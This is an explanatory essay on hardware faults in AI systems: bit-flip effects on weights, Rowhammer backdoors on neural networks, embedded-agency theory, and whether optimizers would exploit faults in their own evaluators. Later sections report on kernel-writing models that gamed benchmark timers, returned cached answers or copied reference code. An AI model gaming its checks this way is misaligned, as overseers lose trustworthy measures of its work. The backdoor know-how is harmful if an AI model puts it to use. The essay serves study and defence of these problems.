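Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped bits in different parts of two small language models during training. These models compare numbers called queries and keys to determine which earlier words are relevant to the current one. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps, which later training steps gradually corrected. A monitor that checks only for sudden jumps could therefore miss the errors with the most lasting effects.

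### One flipped bit in a weight

The effect of a bit flip depends greatly on which bit it is. Many neural networks store each weight in 16-bit floating point (FP16), which has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the number E and the fraction bits spell F, the size of an ordinary value is

2^(E − 15) × (1 + F ÷ 1,024).

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 01110, or 14, and a fraction of 0, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1. GPUHammer ruined networks by flipping the top exponent bit, which turns 01110 into 11110, or 30, and the weight into 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other flips do much less:

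| Bit flipped | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |

A network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products. With an input of 0.1, the original weight contributes 0.05 to the sum. Flipping the weight's lowest fraction bit changes that contribution by about 0.00005, which will almost never affect the answer. Flipping its top exponent bit raises the contribution to about 3,277.

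Nearly all weights are smaller than 2, and FP16 stores all such values with a top exponent bit of 0, so flipping that bit almost always makes a weight larger. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which can spread through every later calculation.

Networks that store weights as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable to bit flips, because flipping one bit changes an integer by at most 128. The integers run from −128 to 127, and the network multiplies each one by a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the worst flip changes a weight of 0.40 to −0.88.

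Xia and colleagues used the same arithmetic to protect gradients, which are usually very small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left, a 0, multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the software has already multiplied all gradients by 65,536 when the error occurs, the exponent is 01111011. The fourth bit is then a 1, so flipping it makes the gradient smaller. After the software divides the gradients by 65,536 again, the network has lost only a tiny correction. This scaling doesn't protect the top exponent bit, which is still 0. Together with checks on the queries and keys, the scaling kept training close to normal on two models of up to about a billion weights and added at most 6.8% to the running time.

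### Planning around a real memory chip

An attacker who could flip any chosen bit would need very few flips to change a network's behaviour. Several published attacks assume this ability when planning a backdoor. A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. One of these attacks, OneFlip, changes a single bit. But Rowhammer can flip only the vulnerable cells of a particular memory chip, and hammering to flip one bit usually flips others nearby.

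Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, tested how much this matters on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. They used OneFlip against an image-recognition network called VGG-16, which was right 93% of the time before the attack:

| Module | Memory pages with vulnerable cells | Triggered images given the attacker's answer | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
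| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The extra flips made the attack less reliable and damaged the network so badly that its owner would probably notice. Some of them hit exponent or sign bits, so OneFlip's assumption of one changed bit in an otherwise intact network was false for all three modules.

ROBBIN first maps the flips that occur repeatedly in a given module. For each candidate placement of weight blocks on vulnerable pages, it then applies every flip those pages would cause and runs the altered network to measure the result. On all three modules, the network gave the attacker's answer for more than 90% of triggered images, and its accuracy on normal images stayed above 85%. A version of ROBBIN that ignored the unintended flips could not exceed 50% success on triggered images without sacrificing accuracy. *BridgeHammer* (2026), a later attack, also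 builds its backdoor from all the flips on the chosen pages.

ROBBIN's success rates overstate what the bit flips contribute, because the trigger patch alone can fool an unaltered network. On a smaller network, ResNet-20, the patch alone worked on 62% of images when the weights were 8-bit and 49% when they were 32-bit. Adding the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. The flips also disappear when the owner reloads the network from disk. Roy and colleagues suggest keeping weights off vulnerable pages, which reduced the success rate to that of the patch alone. On the three modules, avoiding every vulnerable page would make between 7% and 61% of the memory unusable for weights.

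The failure of OneFlip's fault model is also a reason to be cautious about experiments that introduce random errors into training. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values at a time. A real defect may affect one circuit, and only with certain data, so a particular defective chip may not damage the parts of a network that are most sensitive to random flips.

### Different answers from working hardware

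Computers can give unexpected results even when every chip works correctly. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the sum because the computer rounds after each step. For example, FP16 can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2,048 + 2 is 2,050.

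AI chips split long sums among many small processing units and then combine the partial results. How they divide the work can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when run twice.

These differences can change the text a language model writes. The model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Even if the software always picks the token with the highest score, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so from that point on, two answers to the same prompt may have little in common.

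Each addition here rounds as the instruction set specifies. The abstraction that fails is one layer higher, where programmers treat a neural network as a mathematical function with one output for each input. Fixing the order of operations, as Ma and colleagues did, can restore that property, but it may prevent the software from using the fastest method for each workload.

### Hardware-specific bugs in Claude

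The quality of Anthropic's Claude models declined in August and early September 2025, partly because of differences between kinds of hardware. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and needs all three to give equivalent answers.

One bug sent some requests to the wrong group of servers. At its worst, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ (2025). The second, a wrong setting on TPU servers, corrupted the choice of tokens in some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The third, a hidden fault in the TPU compiler, affected an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens, and degraded answers from Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

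The third bug grew out of an earlier rounding problem. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software occasionally discarded the most probable token. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. For example, if the most probable token had a probability of 0.3010, the 16-bit format would round it to about 0.3008. If one step set the minimum for keeping a token at 0.3010 and the next compared the rounded value with that minimum, the token would be discarded.

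Anthropic first added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it replaced the code with a version that fixed the rounding problem, and this exposed the compiler fault. None of the three bugs required a defective chip, but they were hard to trace because each produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

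## Whether an agent must model the hardware it runs on

Anthropic's engineers found those bugs by examining chips and software from the outside. An artificial agent that had to find such faults in itself would have to reason about the computer it was running on. Theorists call such an agent embedded because it is part of the physical world it models and acts on. The best-known mathematical theory of an ideal agent does not cover this situation.

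### An agent outside its world

That theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes and gives each a starting probability of about 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts out about a thousand times less likely. AIXI updates these probabilities as observations arrive and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers treat it as an ideal that real agents might approximate.

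*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent such as AIXI to somebody playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. Every program that AIXI considers likewise takes actions as inputs from outside. None of these programs contains the computation that chooses the actions, so none can describe an event that changes it. AIXI can therefore represent a broken robot arm, as an environment in which some actions stop having an effect, but not damage to its own processor.

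Monitoring the hardware does not solve the problem. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips, but would still expect all its future actions to follow from its present memories, whatever happened to the chips.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the consequences with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning a room properly earns 10 points, misbehaving there costs 100, and the radiation causes misbehaviour on half of all visits. A visit is then worth

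0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 points

on average. But AIXI plans its later actions on the assumption that it will carry them out, so it values a visit at 10 points. After a disastrous visit, its records show a bad action followed by a bad reward, which fits its model perfectly. It goes back, planning to behave properly this time.

Limiting AIXI's computing power so that a real machine could run it creates a different problem. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a version that considers only programs taking at most t steps per turn. Running all those programs takes the agent itself more than t steps per turn. Any program that simulates a world containing the agent must also take more than t steps, so the agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

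### Could sensors and training fill the gap?

Soares also describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize easily, or take all ten by doing a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. The game does not fit Hutter's framework because the reward depends on how the agent computes as well as on the action it sends.

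A reader of So8res's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), a forum post about the paper, asked why the agent couldn't have heat sensors on its hardware, which would make the temperature an ordinary observation. Wyeth largely agrees that the game is a poor counterexample, because an agent with some experience of such situations could learn to predict when it will heat up. In Wyeth's improved version, the heat corrupts the agent's decisions. Even if a sensor measures the temperature, AIXI still plans as if its decisions will be the right ones.

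Bensinger considers training as another remedy in a dialogue between a critic of AIXI and a fictional defender. The defender suggests exposing AIXI to many small, safe hardware changes, such as placing a magnet near a fuse to slow its right arm, and punishing it whenever it approaches danger. The critic replies that this teaches AIXI what its trainers notice, not what is dangerous, and that some dangers give no warning. This objection is strongest for fatal damage. Training could teach an agent a good deal about mild, repeated faults with visible effects, even if the agent explained them incorrectly.

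### Bridging hypotheses

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. Soares wrote that nobody had satisfactorily defined the set of possible worlds that contain a given algorithm, the way to score the algorithm's learning when the world can alter its internals, or the starting probability of each world.

One proposed ingredient is a bridging hypothesis, a belief about how the agent's own data correspond to physical events. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, which assumes that it is one tile in a three-by-three grid. Cai's four neighbours can be black, white or grey, and Cai perceives them as cyan, yellow or magenta. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far:

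| | How tiles change | How tiles look to Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Several rules with exceptions | Each shade always produces the same colour |
| Hypothesis B | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap, and nothing else changes | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would |

The hypotheses predict different colours in future. Hypothesis B implies that Cai's northern sensor is faulty. An agent that could not doubt its sensors would have to accept something like hypothesis A and complicate its model of physics to explain the faulty readings.

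The same reasoning applies to the agent's processor. Bensinger imagines an AI that examines itself under a microscope and finds transistors with positive and negative voltages. It still needs a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its own data. The agent therefore has to learn the map R from physical states to abstract ones, and may get it wrong. Bensinger argues that AIXI has the equivalent of a map that no evidence can revise. The defender in his dialogue fairly replies that nobody had shown mathematically that an agent uncertain about this map would do better.

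### Agents that predict their own mistakes

Several researchers have since tried to work out the mathematics. The 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* discusses an approach to naturalized induction that Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) stays closer to AIXI. It studies the most direct repair, in which the agent explains its actions and its observations by the same rules.

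This repair can fail even in a trivial world that returns each action as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter proved that some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever learning this rule reliably, though nobody knows whether the agent would choose such a sequence. An adjustment to the probabilities restores learning in deterministic worlds.

A more promising version uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can also consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by giving random answers when a definite answer would contradict itself. The oracle lets an agent include programs like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth's version predicts its own later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. It can learn that its actions often go wrong in the radioactive room and avoid going in.

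An agent that doubts its future actions may also doubt them when it has no reason to. Wyeth gives the example of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but would much rather stay put than drown. Suppose arriving is worth 10 points, drowning costs 100, and the agent gives itself a probability q of sinking once it is in the water. Jumping in is worthwhile only if

10(1 − q) − 100q > 0,

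which means q must be below about 9%. An agent that starts at 20% never jumps, so it never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would jump at once, for the same reason that it would return to the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is unavoidable. He also offered a proof that an agent with nearly complete trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked the theorem as broken.

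All these agents have unlimited computing power, but a real agent must also decide how much of its limited capacity to use for modelling the hardware it runs on.

### Choosing a level of description

An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store every detail of it. It cannot even store a complete model of itself, because that model would have to contain itself. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent needs models at several levels of detail. Limited computing power makes it rely mostly on the coarse ones, and it must decide when to switch to a finer one. It must also translate between levels that do not match exactly. A contradiction between two levels may be a harmless approximation, or a sign that one of the models is seriously wrong. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem.

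Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* offers a way to approach this question. An abstraction throws away information but keeps enough to answer a particular set of questions, which Wentworth calls queries. For example, the logical description of a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, treats 0.01 V and 0.02 V as the same 0. It predicts the output correctly except in rare cases when noise interferes. A different abstraction may be better for other queries. A construction crew digging up a road, for instance, needs a map of the water mains as well as a street map.

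Even for a single kind of gate, the logical description can be reliable for some questions and not for others. Suppose noise makes a gate's output wrong once in 10²⁰ operations. Anyone asking about one operation can ignore this. But a chip with a billion gates, each operating a billion times a second, performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it produces a wrong output about every 100 seconds. An agent then can't rely on the logical description to tell whether a day-long calculation was free of errors.

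The software model of a computer has similar limits:

| Query | Does the software model answer it reliably? | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| What is the result of this addition? | Yes, on a healthy processor | None for most purposes |
| Will a month of work on thousands of chips contain an error? | No | Rates of faults and how they cluster |
| Does this particular core multiply correctly? | No | Test results for that core |
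| Can another program infer this secret? | No | Caches, predictors and timing |
| Will reading this row a million times change another row? | No | The layout and sensitivity of the memory |

An agent that deals only with the first kind of query could ignore hardware almost entirely. The other kinds require more information, though not necessarily a model of every transistor.

### Three policies for an embedded agent

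An agent could try to model its hardware in detail. Every belief it has depends on that hardware, and Bensinger argues that the agent's designers cannot be certain how its internal states arise from physics. The agent should therefore test different hypotheses about its hardware, especially if that hardware may change. Knowing what hardware it runs on also lets an agent learn from other machines' failures. For example, an agent that recognises its memory as ordinary DRAM can read about Rowhammer and take precautions before losing any data.

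An agent can use fewer resources by keeping only a fault model and checking important results. Engineers already do this, for example by using row and column sums to check matrix products. The robot in the radioactive room only needs to learn that its actions often go wrong there, which does not require any concept of a transistor.

The policy that takes the least work is to trust the software model until something looks wrong, then investigate at a lower level. This answers Demski and Garrabrant's question about when to switch models, and Meta's engineers used it to trace missing files to one faulty core.

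The fault model is better suited to random bit flips. Even with a perfect description of a chip, an agent cannot predict which bit a neutron will hit next, so a detailed model adds little to an estimate of the error rate. Repeating a calculation catches most of these errors, because a second flip is unlikely to produce the same wrong result. Waiting for anomalies is less reliable, because a flip may change a result too little for anyone to notice.

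Silent errors from defective chips are harder for all three policies. A detailed model of a processor's design describes a processor without defects, so the agent would have to test its own chip to find any. Repeating a calculation on the same core won't catch an error that the core makes every time. An agent that waits for anomalies may see none. In Ma and colleagues' study, for example, training losses on defective machines were nearly normal.

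Deliberately induced faults are the best argument for detailed models, because attackers exploit whatever simpler models leave out. But no agent could track the charge in all its own memory cells. A fault model that relies on error rates also fails here, since an attacker can choose flips that pass a known check, as ECCploit did. A limit on where flips can occur is more robust, because Berger and Naseredini's separation theorem holds for any pattern of flips within that limit. Attacks such as Spectre and RAMBleed leave all the victim's data correct, so the victim has no anomaly to notice.

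These cases favour using the software model for ordinary work and a coarse fault model to decide what to check. An agent needs a more detailed fault model when a check fails, and also before it shares hardware with untrusted programs, since it cannot count on a warning later.

An agent can make bad choices if it uses even a coarse fault model carelessly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 points and the right path 10, but a damaged agent that goes right loses 100. If the agent evaluates the right path by what usually happens when it goes right, it expects −100 and keeps going left. It has to separate the effects of choosing an action from the effects of a fault that makes it take the action.

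### When a recheck is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has calculated a result and must decide whether to check it before acting. Let p be the probability that the result is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong result, and c the cost of a recheck. Assume for now that a recheck catches every error in time to prevent the loss. Acting immediately has an expected loss of pL, while rechecking costs c, so the agent should recheck when

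pL > c.

If one result in a million is wrong and a recheck costs $1, an agent should recheck when an error would lose more than $1 million. An error that would lose $5 million has an expected loss of $5, which justifies the recheck, while one that would lose $100,000 has an expected loss of only 10 cents, so the agent should go ahead without checking. If a recheck disagrees with the original result, the agent needs a third calculation to decide between them, but this happens too rarely to affect the average cost much.

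The rule fails if the fault also affects the check. Let d be the probability that the recheck catches an error that has occurred. The condition becomes

p × d × L > c.

Suppose nine errors in ten come from a defective core that would repeat its mistake. Rechecking on the same core then catches only one error in ten (d = 0.1), so for the $5 million decision the recheck costs $1 and saves only 50 cents on average. Rechecking on a different machine might cost $2 but catch nearly every error, saving almost $5 on average. The agent therefore needs to know how often faults occur and which of them would also affect the recheck. If it assumed that errors in the two runs were independent, it would choose the cheaper recheck and gain false confidence from it.

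The rule also fails if someone chooses when the fault occurs. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions a day, with one error. If errors are random, each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. An attacker who can cause one error a day produces the same average rate but can target the most valuable decision below the $1 million threshold for checking. The agent wouldn't check a decision that could lose $999,999, because it would calculate an expected loss of just under $1, but the attacker can make the full loss almost certain.

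An agent facing an attacker should consider how much damage one successful fault could do, even if faults are rare on average. Suppose only a thousand decisions a day could each lose more than $100,000. Checking all of them costs $1,000 and limits the loss from one induced error to $100,000, if the attacker cannot also corrupt the check. The same caution may apply without a human attacker if an optimizer can gain by causing errors in the program that scores its options.

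### Checks that run on the same hardware

A recheck is also a computation, so the instruction that compares two results could fail and return a match when they differ. The agent could check the comparison, but that check would also run on hardware that might fail, as would every further check.

If the failures are independent, this regress does little harm. Suppose the initial error rate is one in a million and each check misses one error in a hundred. One check reduces the rate of undetected errors to one in 100 million, and a second to one in 10 billion. For the $5 million decision, the first check saves $4.95 on average. The second saves about 5 cents, less than its $1 cost, so the agent can reasonably stop after one.

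Shared faults limit repeated checks just as they limit redundant copies. If one error in ten would fool every check on the machine, the rate of undetected errors never falls below one in 10 million, however many checks the agent runs. A bit flip could also prevent a check by lowering the agent's stored value of p or making it skip the instruction that starts the check. An agent confined to one machine cannot rule this out by reasoning more carefully, because every step of its reasoning runs on that machine.

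Theories of ideal agents can avoid this problem by assumption. Wyeth describes an earlier variant called hardened AIXI, which recalculates at every step what its past actions should have been and attributes any difference from its actual actions to outside interference. This works because the theory assumes the recalculation is always correct. A physical agent can't assume this, so it needs another machine, preferably one with a different design, or a separate comparison circuit like those in lockstep processors. That circuit can fail too, but it is simple enough for engineers to test far more thoroughly than the processors it compares.

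## Whether powerful optimizers would find and use hardware faults

An optimizer generates candidates, such as plans or designs, and keeps the one its evaluator scores highest. The evaluator is a program, so a hardware fault can change its scores. A fault that lowers a candidate's score usually leads the optimizer to keep a different one, but a fault that raises a score far enough causes the optimizer to select that candidate. Even very rare faults could therefore matter in a search that tries enough candidates.

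### An input that corrupts its own score

*chantiel's shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to advanced AI. Suppose programmers have found the right mathematical function f for scoring possible futures and implemented it without bugs. The physical computer computes a slightly different function, g. The two agree on nearly every description of a future, but processing one particular description, W, might make the program read memory in a pattern that flips bits, as in Rowhammer. The flipped bits could make g(W) equal 999,999,999, even though f never exceeds 1.

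An AI that scores every plan with g and carries out the best one will choose the plan that leads to W, even if f gives W a score of zero. The AI only supplies an input and leaves the program's code unchanged, and any computer with the same weakness would return the same score for that input. Chantiel added that an AI could choose its beliefs wrongly in the same way, if it found a model of the world that made the program for judging models return a probability of 1.

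A commenter whom chantiel called Vladimir replied that an agent has good reason to repair such an evaluator. Suppose the agent compares a future in which it keeps the faulty evaluator with one in which it has fixed it. Neither description is W, so even the faulty evaluator scores both correctly and gives the future with the repair a higher score. Chantiel accepted this but answered that it helps only if the agent makes the comparison before its search reaches W. After that, a repair would mean giving up a score of 999,999,999. Greater intelligence doesn't settle which comes first, because it speeds up both the search and the foresight. A human would think of hardware faults in general long before finding a specific input that causes one, but a system that is unusually good at narrow technical problems might find the input first.

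Chantiel's answer holds for an agent that has to protect itself, but designers can protect the evaluator before the first search begins. Vladimir mentioned several ways to do this, including redundant hardware, extra checks, and multiple versions of the software with random low-level differences.

Another commenter objected that an optimizer that only calls its evaluator gets scores but no information about circuits. Whether a fault occurs also depends on what the hardware was doing beforehand, which is not part of the input. On this view, an optimizer would find hardware faults only if somebody gave it the hardware design to search.

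Thompson's experiments at Sussex are evidence against the strong form of this objection. His genetic algorithm was guided only by scores, yet it exploited a slight flaw in the integrator that measured its circuits. But that flaw gave a small, reliable advantage to every circuit that copied its input. W is one input among an enormous number, and a search guided only by scores may never come near it.

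A commenter replying to chantiel also questioned how much the problem matters. The commenter guessed that not knowing how to design an AI with the right goals accounts for at least 80% of the chance of failure, and mistakes in training or coding for most of the rest. The commenter added that accidental hardware faults usually just crash the software. Chantiel agreed about ordinary programs but thought an optimizer much more likely to run into a harmful fault, since it searches for high scores and a fault can produce a very high one.

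### Goodhart's law below the specification

Chantiel described the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or programs optimize for it. The closest variant is extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks the real goal in ordinary cases but departs from it at the extremes. An evaluator that is right on 999,999,999 inputs out of a billion will look excellent in almost any test, but the input it scores highest may be the one it gets wrong.

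Chantiel's argument assumes that the specification is exactly right, so improving the specification cannot remove the danger. Goodhart's law, by contrast, is usually discussed as a problem with the specification. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024), for example, formulates an extreme version of the law about "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme".

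### How often a search would hit a fault

Let q be the fraction of possible inputs on which the evaluator misfires. If an optimizer draws N candidates at random, the chance that at least one of them misfires is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If the probability q of a misfire is one in a billion per candidate, a search over a million candidates has about a 0.1% chance of including a misfire, and a search over ten billion has a 99.995% chance. The risk therefore depends as much on the size of the search as on the quality of the hardware.

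A misfire affects the choice only if it raises a score above the best genuine one. Suppose the best genuine score is 0.9 and a candidate with a score of 0.5 suffers one bit flip in the 64 bits that store it. Only two of the 64 possible flips lift it above 0.9. Flipping the top exponent bit gives about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, which the evaluator can reject because no score should exceed 1. Flipping the lowest exponent bit gives exactly 1, a perfect score that a range check would accept. If only one misfire in a thousand produces a winning score, the useful fraction falls to 10⁻¹²:

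| Fraction of inputs with a winning misfire | 1 million random candidates | 10 billion random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 1% |

Most real optimizers build new candidates from the best earlier ones rather than drawing them at random, and this can make a fault much easier or much harder to reach. Suppose only one of the roughly one billion possible 30-bit inputs triggers a fault. Random search would need hundreds of millions of attempts on average. If every correct bit raised the score a little, a search that changed one bit at a time would need about 30 attempts.

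Rowhammer provides no such hints. A program that opens a row half as often as necessary flips no bits, so it scores the same as if it had never opened the row. A search guided only by scores therefore has nothing to steer it toward opening the row more often. The search may also settle among good candidates in a region where no misfires occur, and further attempts there add nothing to the risk, whatever value the formula gives.

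An optimizer that understands computers doesn't need the score to guide it towards a hardware fault. A language model that has read about Rowhammer can propose a hammering program on its first attempt, if candidates can influence how the evaluator uses memory. They have a great deal of influence when the evaluator runs each candidate as a program, but little when it adds up a fixed list of numbers.

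### Scoring the winners again

A second run on the same machine misses errors that a defective core repeats and bit flips that a candidate causes again in the same vulnerable memory cells. A run on a different machine usually catches both, because defects and vulnerable cells vary from chip to chip.

In the search of ten billion candidates, with q at one in a billion, about ten candidates misfire. If a second machine misfires equally rarely and on unrelated inputs, the chance that any of the ten also misfires there is about one in 100 million. The runner-up may be a misfire as well as the top candidate, so the optimizer has to continue down the list until the two machines agree on a score.

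This filter fails for faults that both machines share. If one misfire in ten comes from an error in the processor's design, a second processor of the same design has a 63% chance of confirming at least one false winner. Rechecking on a processor of a different design reduces this risk. The recheck also loses much of its value if the optimizer can learn from each result, because it is then in effect searching for inputs that trigger faults in both machines.

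### Looking past the intended abstraction

Some people expect skilled attackers, and eventually AI, to find low-level faults because the high-level description doesn't mislead them. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* that hacking is "a sort of reductionism run amok". A hacker looks past the files, permissions and passwords that an ordinary user sees, treats the system as bits, or as electricity and heat, and asks what else those parts can do. Gwern compares this to a burglar who gets past a well-guarded hotel door by cutting through the plasterboard wall of the next room.

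Gwern argues that such unintended openings must exist unless engineers carefully remove them. A permission consists of bits, and at some lower level nothing corresponds to "permission", only circuits that go one way or another. Gwern also thinks that simple optimizers such as evolutionary search have an advantage over experts in finding these openings, because experts may trust a system's official description too much, while these optimizers cannot use it at all.

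Gwern's essay builds on work by Thomas Dullien, who with Mark Seaborn turned Rowhammer into a way to take over a computer. Their attack fits Gwern's account well, because it treated the page tables that enforce permissions as ordinary memory cells. It also took preparation, since they first had to find suitable pairs of addresses to hammer.

The forum commenter anonymousaisafety, who described a career in hardware and software systems, considered such preparation decisive. The commenter argued that Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software, can run code on the target for minutes or days, and knows which bits to flip. The attack also fails if the target crashes, corrects the errors quickly or compares its results with other machines. A satellite computer with fixed software and no way to run outside code meets almost none of the conditions for success. Anonymousaisafety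 concluded that success depends on how much the target allows an attacker to do, not on how intelligent the attacker is.

Many of these conditions are much easier to meet for a candidate program that an optimizer submits to its own evaluator:

| Condition | Evidence from published attacks | Candidate scored on the evaluator's machine |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's code runs on the target | Usually true, though some attacks used only network requests | True, because scoring the candidate means running it |
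| The attacker knows the hardware | Phoenix required detailed study of one manufacturer's memory | Often true, since programs can usually identify the hardware |
| The attacker has enough time | Phoenix took as little as 109 seconds, while GPUThor needed about four days of preparation | Each run may be short, but the search may last for weeks |
| Error correction is absent or weak | ECCploit and GPUThor both got past it | Depends on the machine |
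| No other machine checks the result | Phoenix and GPUThor each corrupted a single computer | Depends on whether the designers recheck winners elsewhere |

GPUThor succeeded against error correction, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) also reported. This counts against anonymousaisafety's argument, though the commenter did acknowledge attacks on memory with slow scrubbing. The commenter's point about redundancy has held up better, because an attacker would have to produce the same useful error on several machines at nearly the same moment, even though their vulnerable cells are in different places. Voting doesn't protect against Spectre, because Spectre leaves every result correct.

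Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory, which also supports anonymousaisafety's view. Criminals have easier methods, such as persuading people to install malicious software. An optimizer that can only submit candidates to an evaluator has fewer alternatives, but it too would probably find ordinary software loopholes first.

### What optimizers have exploited

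Most older examples involve errors in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes a program that had to bring landing aircraft to a gentle stop. It found a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded it as zero. Another program, playing a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, made moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed, and forfeited the game.

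In both cases the processor did what its instruction set specifies. The programs exploited differences between mathematics and a normally working computer, which has finite memory and cannot hold every integer in a fixed number of bits. The collection also includes Thompson's circuit, which did use physical effects, as did Layzell's evolved "radio".

AI systems that write GPU kernels provide the best recent evidence. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. Benchmarks score kernels on speed if their results are correct. *KernelBench*, a widely used benchmark, started and stopped its timer on the GPU's main stream, or queue of work. During training, the model behind *CUDA-L1* (2025) learned to write code that put the work on additional streams, so the timer could stop before that work finished.

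*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains that such a timer measures little more than the time needed to launch the kernel. If the calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the launch takes 0.01, the kernel seems a thousand times faster than it is. A later correctness check can still pass, because the work has finished by then.

Other generated kernels saved an earlier answer and returned it again. *CUDA-L1* reports that this sometimes passed even when the input changed, because the saved answer was close enough to the correct one. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that returned a placeholder during the timed run and calculated its contents only when the benchmark checked them.

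Cruder tricks were also common. The model in *Kevin* (2025) copied the reference program, or wrote a broken kernel along with code that fell back on the reference when the kernel failed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including kernels that run but whose results are never used.

These cases confirm part of chantiel's argument. The evaluator was meant to reward programs that were correct and fast, but it implemented something slightly different, and optimizers found the difference without being instructed to look for it. The differences were all in software, though, and many were easy to reach. For instance, falling back on the reference program immediately earned a small reward, so training could reinforce it.

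Benchmark designers responded in several ways. *Kevin* scored any kernel containing certain words as zero, which stops known tricks but not new ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) ran the apparent winners on hidden tests with four kinds of input, then asked two language models to judge whether the code performed the required calculation. These judges also run on hardware, and *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes research on attacks that use the hardware AI models run on to make chatbots give faulty answers.

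*SOL-ExecBench* also clears the GPU's cache before every timed run. Repeating the same operation leaves data in the cache, which can make later runs faster than they would be in normal use. This hardware effect changes the score but involves no fault.

*RealisticTritonBench* keeps its timer and accuracy test in separate processes, where the kernel cannot alter them, and tests the accuracy of a whole AI model that uses the kernel. This separation is a good defence against software tricks but would be weaker against Rowhammer, since the page-table attack by Seaborn and Dullien breaks the separation between processes. Scoring the kernel again on another machine would defend better against Rowhammer.

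### AI systems that search for hardware flaws

AI had become very good at finding security flaws by late 2026, but most of the published discoveries concern software. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the start-up code of most servers. Security auditors had missed it since 2008, and Google's AI also found it independently. An attacker can corrupt the firmware's memory by sending a malformed message to a server that is starting up over a network.

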